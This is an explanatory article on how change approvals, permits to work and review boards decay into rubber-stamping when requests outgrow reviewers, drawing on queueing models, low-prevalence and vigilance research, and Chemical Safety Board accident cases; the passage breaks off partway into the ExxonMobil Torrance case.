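# Review fatigue and rubber-stamping when change approvals outgrow reviewers

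## What is a change approval, and when has it become a rubber stamp?

A change approval is permission that someone must get before doing something risky, such as altering a chemical reactor, welding beside a fuel line or giving an untested drug to volunteers. The person who wants to act describes the plan, a second person or a committee examines it, and work starts only if they agree. Chemical plants, hospitals and research laboratories all rely on approvals, and the law often requires them. Approvals exist because some mistakes are easy to catch in a written plan but very damaging if caught later, and because people who are keen to get on with a job are not well placed to see what is wrong with it.

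Examining a request takes time, though. When requests arrive faster than reviewers can read them, reviewers may keep signing but examine each request less. Plants and research institutions have had this problem for decades. It now also arises with AI systems, which can plan experiments faster than a person can check them.

### Management of change

For American chemical plants the governing text is OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a regulation (29 CFR 1910.119) that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued in 1992. It covers sites that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place, with some exceptions. Paragraph (l) obliges the employer to have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures,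 and for changes to buildings that affect the process. Engineers call this procedure management of change, or MOC. Before any change goes ahead, it has to address five matters:

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- the authorisation it requires

Workers whose jobs the change affects must also hear about it and receive training before the process starts up again.

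The rule names no approver and sets no minimum time for a review. OSHA suggests, in non-binding guidance attached to the rule, that a checklist and one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex design change may call for a formal hazard evaluation and approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. One plant's MOC log can therefore hold approvals that took very different amounts of work.

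The one exemption is a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn steel valve for a new one of the same specification, for example, needs no MOC. OSHA's guidance gives changing from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change that a plant needs to evaluate. Without the exemption, every spare part would need a review. But it also means that somebody, often a maintenance engineer in a hurry, decides whether a replacement counts as a change before any reviewer sees it, and a change mistaken for a replacement in kind gets no review.

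Temporary changes are not exempt. OSHA's guidance attributes a number of catastrophes to them and advises plants to set and monitor a time limit, since a temporary fix tends to become permanent if nobody is watching. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, went a little further in *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin prompted by two incidents in 1998. The bulletin recommended that plants apply MOC to operational deviations and variances (written permissions to depart temporarily from a safety procedure) as well as to planned changes.

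### Permits to work

A permit to work is narrower than an MOC. It authorises one job and states its hazards and precautions. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists typical cases: welding, entering a vessel, cutting into pipework that carries hazardous substances, and work that needs electrical or mechanical isolation. A responsible person, commonly a supervisor, assesses the work and issues the permit. The fitters or contractors doing the job receive it and sign to show they understand the risks and precautions. When they finish, they hand the permit back so operators know the equipment can return to service.

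The same work may need both kinds of approval. If a plant wants to add a bypass around a control valve, it needs an MOC because the bypass alters the process, and a hot-work permit because welding the bypass into place is hazardous. Under the OSHA rule, the permit has to document the fire precautions, the authorised dates and the object to be welded.

*A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (Riley and Weyman, 1995) examined how small and medium-sized British chemical companies used permits day to day. It drew on 50 interviews with fitters, supervisors and managers at 19 firms, and on the firms' permit forms. Most of the firms issued fewer than four permits a day, while petrochemical sites issued more than 20. Nearly all the forms had space to describe the work and the precautions, but only 20 percent had space to identify the hazards, which authorisers often did in their heads. Permits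 at 17 of the firms included a provision for handing them back, but interviewees described fitters who had gone home without returning theirs.

### Review committees

At research institutions, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) decides whether to approve research on human subjects. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. Each has at least five members from varied backgrounds, who may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. They consider, among other things, whether the study minimises risks, selects subjects fairly and tells people enough to decide whether to take part. The board can approve the study, require modifications or disapprove it.

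The number of people who review a study depends on its risk. Full review takes place at a meeting. The Food and Drug Administration's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB Functions and Operations*, require a majority of members to attend, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and a majority of those present to vote in favour. Expedited review needs only the chair or one experienced member chosen by the chair. It is available for listed kinds of research that carry no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to studies already approved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines minimal risk by comparison with the harm or discomfort people ordinarily encounter in daily life or routine examinations. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or require modifications, but disapproving it requires full review.

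An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and at many institutions it also reviews work with other biohazards. The guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, call for at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The guidelines have traditionally had no equivalent of the IRB's expedited review. Instead, they sort experiments by risk. The committee must approve some experiments before they start, but an investigator may begin certain lower-risk ones as soon as they file a registration, and the committee reviews those afterwards.

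An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews animal experiments. For federally funded work, it also has at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist with experience of animal research, a nonscientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Any member can call for full committee review. If nobody does, one or more designated members may review the protocol. Like the IRB's expedited reviewer, they can approve it, ask for changes or send it to the full committee, but they cannot refuse it.

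### The test for a rubber stamp

Rubber-stamping means approving in a way that hardly depends on what the request contains. The test is whether the reviewer would have decided differently if the request had been unsafe. If a plan is sound, approval by someone who studied it for an hour looks the same as approval by someone who never opened the file, and only an unsafe plan would reveal the difference. Speed, boredom and a long record without refusals are grounds for suspicion, but they are indirect evidence. The test doesn't measure effort, so a conscientious reviewer who reads every page but lacks the expertise to recognise the hazard also fails it.

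The test uses three quantities. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the reviewer approves. Prevalence is the share of requests that are truly unsafe. The detection rate is the share of those unsafe requests that the reviewer stops. Managers usually have the approval rate because they can read it from a log, but it can't show on its own whether approval has become a rubber stamp.

If 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 requests at random also approves 970. Each random rejection has a 3 percent chance of landing on an unsafe request, so this reviewer stops 0.9 unsafe requests on average and approves about 29. There is about a 40 percent chance that the reviewer stops none.

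| Reviewer | Approved | Unsafe requests stopped (of 30) | Safe requests rejected (of 970) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 970 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Middling | 970 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Random | 970 | about 1 | about 29 | 3% |
| Rejects only safe requests | 970 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

All four have an approval rate of 97 percent. The algebra shows why the log cannot separate them. Write $A$ for the approval rate, $p$ for prevalence, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects. Then

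$$A = 1 - [\,p\,d + (1-p)\,f\,]$$

Even when $A$ and $p$ are known, the equation has two unknowns, but it still limits detection to at most $(1-A)/p$. If 60 of the 1,000 requests had been unsafe, a reviewer who rejected only 30 could have stopped at most half of them. A reviewer who approves everything has a detection rate of zero, provided that at least one request was unsafe.

A low approval rate doesn't show real scrutiny either. A reviewer who decides each request by tossing a coin will reject about 15 of the 30 unsafe requests, but also about 485 safe ones. The sign of real scrutiny is a gap between $d$ and $f$. In a pure rubber stamp the two are equal, because the content of a request doesn't affect the decision.

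Real logs are harder to interpret than this, because reviewers often have options besides approving and rejecting. An IRB that sends a protocol back three times before approving it may have done its job well, but the log still shows an approval. The approval rate is even less informative for expedited review, because the reviewer has no power to reject a protocol. An analyst would also have to count required modifications and referrals to the full board, then check whether they addressed real hazards or wording.

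The larger difficulty is that nobody knows $p$ or $d$ in ordinary operation. If reviewers could identify every unsafe request, they would have stopped them all. One way to estimate detection is a seeded test, in which someone submits a request known to be bad. GAO did something similar in an undercover investigation reported in 2009. It invented a medical device, wrote a research protocol for it and approached three independent IRBs. One board approved the protocol and later ceased operations. A single fake protocol is far too little to estimate a detection rate, but it is direct evidence of whether reviewers catch unsafe requests, and such evidence is scarce. In its 2023 report, GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies overseeing IRBs had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. The agencies inspect boards for compliance with the regulations, but a board can comply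 fully and still miss the danger in a study.

### Slow, perfunctory and missing reviews

People who complain that an approval system has broken down may mean that reviews take too long, that reviews happen in name only, or that work goes ahead without prior review. Riley and Weyman found all three problems at the 19 firms they studied.

Delay was the most common complaint, raised by 40 percent of those interviewed. At most sites, workers had trouble finding anyone who could authorise a permit. Such delays are costly and annoying, but a slow review can still be a good one. Riley and Weyman found little sign of managers pressing people to start without a permit, and staff accepted that they might have to wait. When a system is slow, the delay is visible in its backlog of unreviewed requests.

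Perfunctory review is harder to see, because the paperwork is complete. Some authorisers wrote "gloves and goggles" on every permit without really considering the hazards. Some permits described the job only as "maintenance work", which could cover almost anything a fitter did. These are rubber stamps by the counterfactual test, since the same words would have gone onto the permit for a dangerous job. Most of these firms issued fewer than four permits a day. The survey does not match particular habits to particular workloads, but it does suggest that review can become perfunctory without a large volume of requests.

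Sometimes work starts without any review. Riley and Weyman describe permits "catching up" with the work, where the form followed a job that had already begun. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) gives clearer cases from an inspection programme that began in 2007. Refineries had installed a control valve bypass, changed an alarm set point and put up a light wood or metal shed near a hydrocracker (a unit that breaks down heavy oil under high pressure), all without an MOC. Others had used a shed or break area as a temporary control room, also without an MOC.

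Changes that bypass review affect neither the approval rate nor the detection rate a reviewer would measure, because nobody submitted a request. If 10 of the 30 unsafe changes in the earlier example had bypassed the procedure, a perfect reviewer would have stopped the other 20 and could truthfully report a detection rate of 100 percent, even though a third of the unsafe changes went ahead. To find unreviewed changes, someone has to compare the plant as it stands with the changes on file.

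## Why does review get worse when requests outrun reviewers?

If a plant's reviewers have 40 hours a month for change requests, and each request takes two hours to examine properly, they can handle 20 a month. Backlogs can form even when fewer than 20 arrive, because requests don't come at even intervals. Some weeks bring more than reviewers can handle, and they can't get ahead in quiet weeks because later requests haven't arrived yet.

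### The arithmetic of a full queue

Write $\mu$ for the number of requests the reviewers can handle in a month and $\lambda$ for the number that arrive. In the simplest queueing model, arrivals and review times both vary at random, and the mean time from submission to decision, in months, is

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

With $\mu = 20$, this gives:

| Requests per month | Mean time to a decision |
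|---|---|
| 10 | 3 days |
| 15 | 6 days |
| 18 | 15 days |
| 19 | 1 month |
| 20 | no limit |

Going from 10 requests to 18 adds 12 days. One more request a month adds another 15.

Uneven requests make the delay longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people reviewing AI output with a more general formula, in which the mean wait before a review begins is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot s$$

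Here $\rho$ is the share of capacity in use, $s$ is the mean review time and $c$ is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. At 18 requests a month, $\rho$ is 0.9 and $s$ is a twentieth of a month, or 1.5 days. If every review took exactly two hours, a decision would take about 8 days on average, including the review itself. If the mean stayed at two hours but a few very long reviews raised the standard deviation to four hours, a decision would take about 35 days. Plants that use the same procedure for minor valve changes and major redesigns can expect delays closer to 35 days than to 8.

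When requests arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the backlog keeps growing unless reviewers spend less time on each one. Suppose reviewers have 40 hours a month and 60 requests arrive. If they keep spending two hours on each request, they finish 20, the backlog grows by 40 a month, and after six months they are a year behind. If they clear all 60, each request gets 40 minutes. Even conscientious reviewers face this choice, because giving every request two hours would take 120 hours a month.

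Hiring reviewers helps, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output, argues that hiring raises capacity linearly at best, while the volume of AI output can compound. The argument applies only where submissions can grow freely. A hospital that uses AI to help a fixed staff with diagnosis controls its own caseload, so review there may keep pace. The number of unsafe requests can also grow even as requests get safer on average. If monthly requests rise from 20 to 60 while the unsafe share falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent, the expected number of unsafe requests rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

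### How an overloaded system adjusts

If nobody adds reviewers or cuts the number of requests, an approval system with 60 requests and time for 20 can adjust in these ways:

- It can wait. Reviewers keep spending two hours on each request, and the other 40 join the backlog.
- Reviewers can hurry and give each request 40 minutes.
- They can bundle, putting three jobs under one approval. Twenty two-hour reviews then cover all 60 jobs, and each job still gets 40 minutes.
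- They can reuse old approvals. If 40 jobs go ahead under permission that someone gave for similar work in the past, the other 20 get two hours each and the 40 get nothing.
- Staff can act first and leave the review for later, as with the permits that Riley and Weyman described "catching up" with the work.

Waiting is the only one of these options that protects the two-hour review of every job, and people complain about it most. The others keep work moving by spreading the same 40 hours more thinly or less evenly. That can be reasonable. Three jobs on the same pipe may share most of their hazards, so a reviewer can read the common background once. An old approval may still be good if nothing relevant has changed. But somebody has to check that the jobs are alike, and that takes time too. The Chemical Safety Board has investigated accidents in which approvals were bundled or late.

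### Choosing what to skim

Hurried reviewers are unlikely to give every request the same 40 minutes. A sensible one would glance at each, guess how risky it is and spend time accordingly. Bartolucci and Vivo work out the best way to do this. Let $\pi$ be the reviewer's estimate, after a glance, of the chance that a piece of work contains an error. $K$ is the loss if the error gets through, $\kappa$ measures how fast review time reduces the remaining risk, and $\theta$ is the cost of a unit of review time, including the delay it causes for everything else in the queue. The reviewer should then approve unread anything for which

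$$\pi < \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

and spend time $r = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\kappa K \pi}{\theta}$ on the rest. A busier queue raises $\theta$, so more work goes through unread and the remainder gets less time.

The effect can be large. In one of their worked examples, drafts with less than an 11 percent chance of error get no review. When risky drafts become more common but the total number stays the same, reviewing takes up more of the team's time, $\theta$ triples, and the threshold rises to 33 percent. A draft with a 30 percent chance of error now gets no review. By the formula, one with a 50 percent chance gets about a quarter of the time it would have had before. The reviewers in this model aren't tired, bored or biased. They respond to the queue, and they spend less time on a draft with the same chance of error when risky drafts are more common.

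Bartolucci and Vivo derive this from assumptions and don't test it on real reviewers. The most important assumption for safety approvals is that a glance gives the reviewer useful information about risk. If a dangerous change looks routine, as in OSHA's example of steel and brass, the reviewer skips a request that needed review. The formula also assumes that the reviewer takes the full loss $K$ into account, but at a plant, most of that loss would fall on the people near the equipment. With $\theta$ fixed, a reviewer who counts only a tenth of the loss will set a threshold ten times higher.

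Skimming may not save much time, because errors that reviewers miss can take time to fix later. In one of the paper's simulations, each draft gets a half-hour review and 15 percent need repair later. Including repairs, a draft takes about 51 minutes of human attention on average.

### When unsafe requests are rare

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer has little to gain personally from careful reading if nearly every request is safe. If 3 percent of requests are unsafe, a reviewer who spends two hours on each one reads for about 67 hours per unsafe request. If one in 1,000 is unsafe, that rises to 2,000 hours, which for a reviewer with 40 hours a month means just over four years of mostly finding nothing. The plant may well find this worthwhile, since an explosion costs far more than 2,000 hours of reading.

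Psychologists have studied a much faster version of this problem, called the low-prevalence effect. For a 2005 paper in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like the x-ray images that baggage screeners see. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the displays did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern and then eliminated most of it. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit in 1,400 displays. Targets appeared in 50, 10 or 2 percent of displays, depending on the block. Half the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

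| Share of displays with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. If they are right, that is good news for people reading documents, who have time to catch such a slip. But each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition. The rise from 4 to 10 percent was not statistically significant, but with so few people that is weak evidence that rarity has no effect once people can correct themselves.

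Later results suggest that hasty key presses only partly explain why people miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a 2007 study in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help them find more rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, and these also produced more false alarms. Experience doesn't seem to protect people much either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same problem in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

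The rarity of each kind of target also matters. Players of a phone game about baggage screening found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This is worrying for safety review because "unsafe" covers many hazards. A reviewer who sees a bad request every few months may never have seen one with a particular fault.

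### Reluctance to object

People may miss rare targets because they stop being able to recognise them or because they become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two explanations. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they say "target".

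*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. The standardised effect was 1.80, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. People's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but its true size is probably smaller, because the most extreme results came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

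A change of criterion alone can let many more unsafe requests through. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, and a reviewer stops 84 percent of the unsafe ones and rejects 16 percent of the safe ones. That reviewer approves about 5 unsafe requests. In the textbook version of signal detection theory, an equally perceptive reviewer who is more reluctant to object might stop 50 percent of the unsafe requests and reject 2 percent of the safe ones, which would mean approving 15 unsafe requests.

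| Reviewer | Unsafe requests stopped (of 30) | Safe requests rejected (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to object | 25 | 154 | 82% |
| Reluctant to object | 15 | 22 | 96% |

The reluctant reviewer lets through 15 unsafe requests instead of 5. They are still over 20 times more likely to reject an unsafe request than a safe one, so they aren't rubber-stamping. Colleagues will probably also find them much easier to work with.

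When targets are rare and false alarms are annoying, it is sensible to demand more evidence before reporting a target. If that explains the low-prevalence effect, changing the payoff should change the behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports the same for those two influences.

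But people also get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. Dewis and colleagues do not claim that it explains the whole effect, partly because some competing statistical models fitted almost equally well. The study also relied on people reporting their own lapses.

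On displays without a target, people took slightly longer when their minds were wandering. This is a problem for managers who use reading time to judge scrutiny, because a reviewer who has a file open for an hour may have spent part of it thinking about something else.

Real reviewers may also learn less about their mistakes than most of these participants did. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people heard after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Someone who approves a plan may never hear whether it was dangerous, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on approvals. In some classification experiments without feedback, people even broadened their definition of a target as real ones became scarcer. A reviewer who did the same would start objecting to harmless details as dangerous plans became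 rarer.

### Attention over a long sitting

Vigilance declines the longer someone watches. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how detection fell steeply during the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly afterwards. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews and similar teams, puts the first drop at about 10 percent and reports that in many later experiments at least half of the final loss came within 15 minutes.

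Some of this research applies well to overloaded reviewers. The same chapter reports that performance falls further when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, reports that in Mackworth's work a half-hour break, feedback on performance or a telephone call could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so a memo urging reviewers to do the same may not help.

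Complexity does not have a consistent effect on this decline. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and showed little or no decline, though they missed many signals from the start. Other experiments with several displays found a steeper decline than usual.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people watching for signals became more reluctant to report them, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at detecting them. More recent studies, which Hemmerich and colleagues review, point mostly to reluctance and to lapses in which people stop paying attention altogether. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, consider the question open after more than 75 years of research.

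This makes it harder to separate fatigue from a sensible response to rarity. Someone new to the clock test doesn't know how often the hand will jump twice. After half an hour they have learned that it hardly ever does, so it is reasonable for them to demand more evidence before reporting one. Part of what looks like tiredness could be learning, but probably not all of it, because a break restores performance without making double jumps more common.

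### Trust in a reliable source

People check less when they are monitoring something that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review distinguished two versions of this. In automation complacency, an operator monitors a system too little and misses its failures. In automation bias, a person accepts a system's advice instead of looking for other evidence. According to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, which draws on that review, inattention is central to both, and both tend to increase with workload.

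People become less watchful when a system rarely fails. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper on medical decision support, says people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. An overloaded reviewer could easily meet all three conditions at the end of the day.

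*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency in pilots from the decline in vigilance over a long watch. A pilot can be fresh and still pay little attention to an autopilot that has never failed. A reviewer might treat a screening program, or an engineer whose last 200 requests were fine, the same way. Applying this to engineers is an extrapolation, since these studies are about complacency toward machines.

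Some of this trust is reasonable, because a good record is evidence that the next request is safe. But the record has little bearing on a new kind of request, and it is a mistake to rely on it there.

### More than one signature

Adding a second reviewer may not make approvals safer, because each reviewer may relax when the other is there. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people feel less answerable for the outcome, and social loafing when they put in less effort. If two reviewers each stop half of the unsafe requests and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 75 percent. But if both reviewers' detection rates fall to 29 percent, the pair stops about 50 percent, the same as one reviewer working alone at the original rate.

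Even when both reviewers check carefully, a second signature may add no protection, because reviewers with the same training can overlook the same hazard.

Search experiments offer only a little evidence on whether people are less careful when they share a review. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried pairing searchers, among other remedies, and it did not increase detection of rare targets. The summary of those experiments doesn't establish whether the partners slacked off or missed the same things. Two people looking at one display are also rather different from five departments signing a form in turn, where the last signer can see four earlier approvals. Seeing those approvals probably makes the last signer less careful, but a search experiment can't show that.

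### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict that overloaded reviewers will miss more hazards, so a rise in missed hazards is not evidence for one over another. They make different predictions about what else would make review worse and what would improve it.

| Explanation | Detection should fall when | Detection should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | minutes per request shrink | each request gets more time |
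| Tiring attention | a sitting goes on | the reviewer takes a break |
| Rarity | unsafe requests become rarer | unsafe requests become more common, or finding them pays better |
| Trust in a reliable source | the source builds up a good record | the source makes visible mistakes |
| Shared responsibility | more people sign | one person answers for the decision |

Suppose the plant with 60 requests a month triples its reviewers, so that every request gets two hours again. Detection should return to its old level if lack of time was the whole problem. But if reviewers were skimming because faults are rare, the extra hours may make little difference, since each reviewer still finds almost nothing and has the same reasons to skim. A manager who only ever adds staff is assuming that lack of time is the cause.

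The timing of mistakes can help distinguish fatigue from the effect of unsafe requests being rare. If reviewers see requests in random order and miss more unsafe requests at the end of a sitting than at the start, rarity is a poor explanation, unless the reviewers are new and still learning how rare unsafe requests are. The order needs to be random because reviewers may otherwise save the hard requests for last or do them first.

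How often reviewers reject safe requests also helps show why review has gotten worse. Reviewers who have become reluctant to object should reject fewer requests of every kind, which would raise the approval rate. Reviewers who are just short of time may be unable to tell good requests from bad, and cautious ones might reject more, so the approval rate could fall. In both cases, reviewers would catch fewer bad requests.

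### How far a search screen resembles a proposal

Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per display on average. At that speed people can respond before they have finished looking, but this is unlikely to explain why someone misses a hazard in a two-hour review. Fleck and Mitroff made a similar point about radiologists, who typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on an x-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. They cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on readers' accuracy. Later work did find an effect in radiologists, so slower reading is at best a partial defence.

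Mackworth's results are harder to apply to change review. The double jump was gone in an instant, so a moment's inattention meant a miss. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a screening image stays up until the reader moves on. A proposal does too, so a reviewer whose attention drifts can reread it. They may not, especially with 59 more requests waiting.

In other respects, a proposal is harder to review than any of these tasks. Everyone in the experiments knew what a tool or a letter T looked like, and the target was on the screen. The danger in a chemical process may come from a precaution that the author left out, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing what should be there. Search experiments provide very little evidence about how rarity or fatigue affects that kind of reasoning. However, a reviewer can telephone the author or ask a colleague, which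 the participants couldn't do.

The shift towards reluctance seems the most likely of these effects to carry over, because it doesn't depend on fleeting signals and appears in trained professionals. The 7 and 30 percent figures should not be expected to carry over. The resemblance is much closer when an approval takes seconds, as when a doctor dismisses a drug alert or a programmer lets an AI agent run one more command.

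## What did the Chemical Safety Board find behind approvals that had been signed?

Accident investigations examine real approvals more directly than search experiments do, because investigators can read the signed forms and interview the people who relied on them. In three accidents the Chemical Safety Board investigated, someone had signed a document that should have caught the danger. Reviewers at one plant signed late, managers at a refinery reused an old permission, and an operator at another refinery put 15 jobs on one permit.

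The Board's cases show in some detail what people checked before they signed, but they can't be used to estimate how often approvals like these end harmlessly, because the Board investigates accidents.

### A review that began after the restart

The CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) concerns a plant in Louisiana that makes ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns separates propylene from propane, and two heat exchangers called reboilers supply the heat. Hot water runs through tubes inside each reboiler and boils the propane around them. The original 1967 design had no valves between the reboilers and the column, so a relief valve on top of the column also protected the reboilers.

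The water left an oily deposit in the tubes, and the column had to stop while workers cleaned them. In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the two reboilers, so that one reboiler could run during cleaning of the other. But the new valves could cut a reboiler off from the relief valve. If someone then let hot water into that reboiler, any liquid propane trapped inside would expand until the vessel burst.

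Federal rules required the plant to complete an MOC before making the change. This is what happened in 2001:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The unit shuts down, and workers fit the valves during the shutdown |
| 1 February | Staff carry out the pre-startup safety review |
| 20 February | The shutdown ends |
| 2 March | The MOC begins |
| 6 April | The MOC receives approval |

The plant had been running with the new valves for 10 days when the MOC began and for 45 days when it ended.

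Six departments took part: operations, maintenance, technical, environmental, safety and project engineering. Their managers ticked "yes", "no" or "n/a" on a checklist, one after another and often without leaving their offices. None of them noticed the danger of overpressure. The CSB picked out four wrong answers:

- The valves did not need car seals, which are devices that lock a valve open or closed.
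- The existing operating procedures were adequate. In fact the plant had only a generic procedure for starting any reboiler, last revised in 1996. It assumed that the process fluid was inside the tubes, the reverse of how these two reboilers worked.
- The change did not need a process hazard analysis, a formal study in which a team works through what could go wrong.
- The valves met all codes and standards, or the question did not apply.

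The CSB concluded from these answers that the reviewers had thought mostly about paperwork and maintenance for the valves, not about how the valves would affect the rest of the process. The checklist didn't help, because the only overpressure protection it mentioned was a car seal, when a relief valve on each reboiler could have been a better choice.

One MOC covered all six heat exchangers. The CSB does not list this among the causes, but a shared review makes it easier to overlook how one piece of equipment differs from the rest. These two reboilers differed from the arrangement in the generic procedure.

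Careful people miss hazards too, so missing one doesn't make a review a rubber stamp. The CSB believes a formal hazard analysis would have been the best opportunity to find this hazard. But a hazard analysis team studied this part of the plant in 2001 and considered what would happen if the new valves were closed when they should be open. It predicted only a minor process upset. The managers might therefore have missed the danger even if they had spent much longer on the form, although another team did find it five years later.

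The pre-startup safety review is better evidence of rubber-stamping, because managers approved the form even though staff had left several important questions blank. Staff had to circle an answer to each of its 21 questions, but nobody answered whether a hazard analysis had been completed, or whether the relief valves were lined up and the block valves sealed open.

Objecting also costs more when a change is reviewed late. If an objection costs $10,000 while the change is still a drawing and $1 million once the plant is running, a reviewer who weighs that cost against the expected loss from an accident would need to think an accident 100 times as likely before objecting to the late change. This may not have mattered much at Williams, because the reviewers could have asked for seals on the valves without a redesign. The delay matters more as a sign of what people thought the MOC was for. In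 the CSB's view, they treated it as a way to satisfy a regulation after the fact.

### A safety fix that skipped review

In 2006 a new hazard analysis team noticed that the reboilers might not have enough pressure relief and recommended that the plant consider locking open at least one valve on each. The plant marked this action complete in January 2010, but staff had sealed open a valve only on the reboiler in use. The standby reboiler, which sat behind closed valves, still had no path to a relief valve.

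Installing the seal was itself a change that required an MOC and a pre-startup safety review, but Williams did neither. The CSB thinks this was probably because key operations staff didn't know an MOC was required. A pre-startup review would have included checking the equipment, and the reviewer might have noticed that one reboiler had no seal.

Over the next few years, people relied on a seal that wasn't there:

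- In 2008 an outside engineer warned Williams by email that the reboilers lacked protection. Williams opened no new action, because it expected the seals recommended in 2006 to solve the problem.
- In 2011 another hazard analysis team saw that the action was marked complete. It listed seals on both reboilers as existing safeguards without checking the equipment, and asked for an update to the drawing.
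- In May 2012 the employee responsible for the drawing wrote in an email that only the reboiler in service was supposed to have a seal, and added a note to the drawing to match. Managers approved the 2011 action as complete.

The note on the drawing was accurate and contradicted the safeguard the 2011 team had relied on. Someone who compared the two could have found the problem 13 months before the explosion.

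On 13 June 2013 the flow of hot water dropped, and an operations supervisor went to find out why. The supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. Liquid propane had collected unnoticed inside it during 16 months on standby. The reboiler exploded about three minutes later. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

The signatures of 2001 were only part of the problem. By 2008 Williams had received two warnings about the hazard and had chosen a remedy. After that, the approvals that mattered most were those that closed actions, and before the accident, closing an action required only telling the coordinator that it was done.

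### A permission from three years earlier

The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes a variance that managers used twice. A unit at the California refinery used hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. It held hydrocarbons on one side and air on the other, and the two had to stay apart. An electrostatic precipitator at the end of the air side removed dust from exhaust gas with charged plates, which spark in normal operation.

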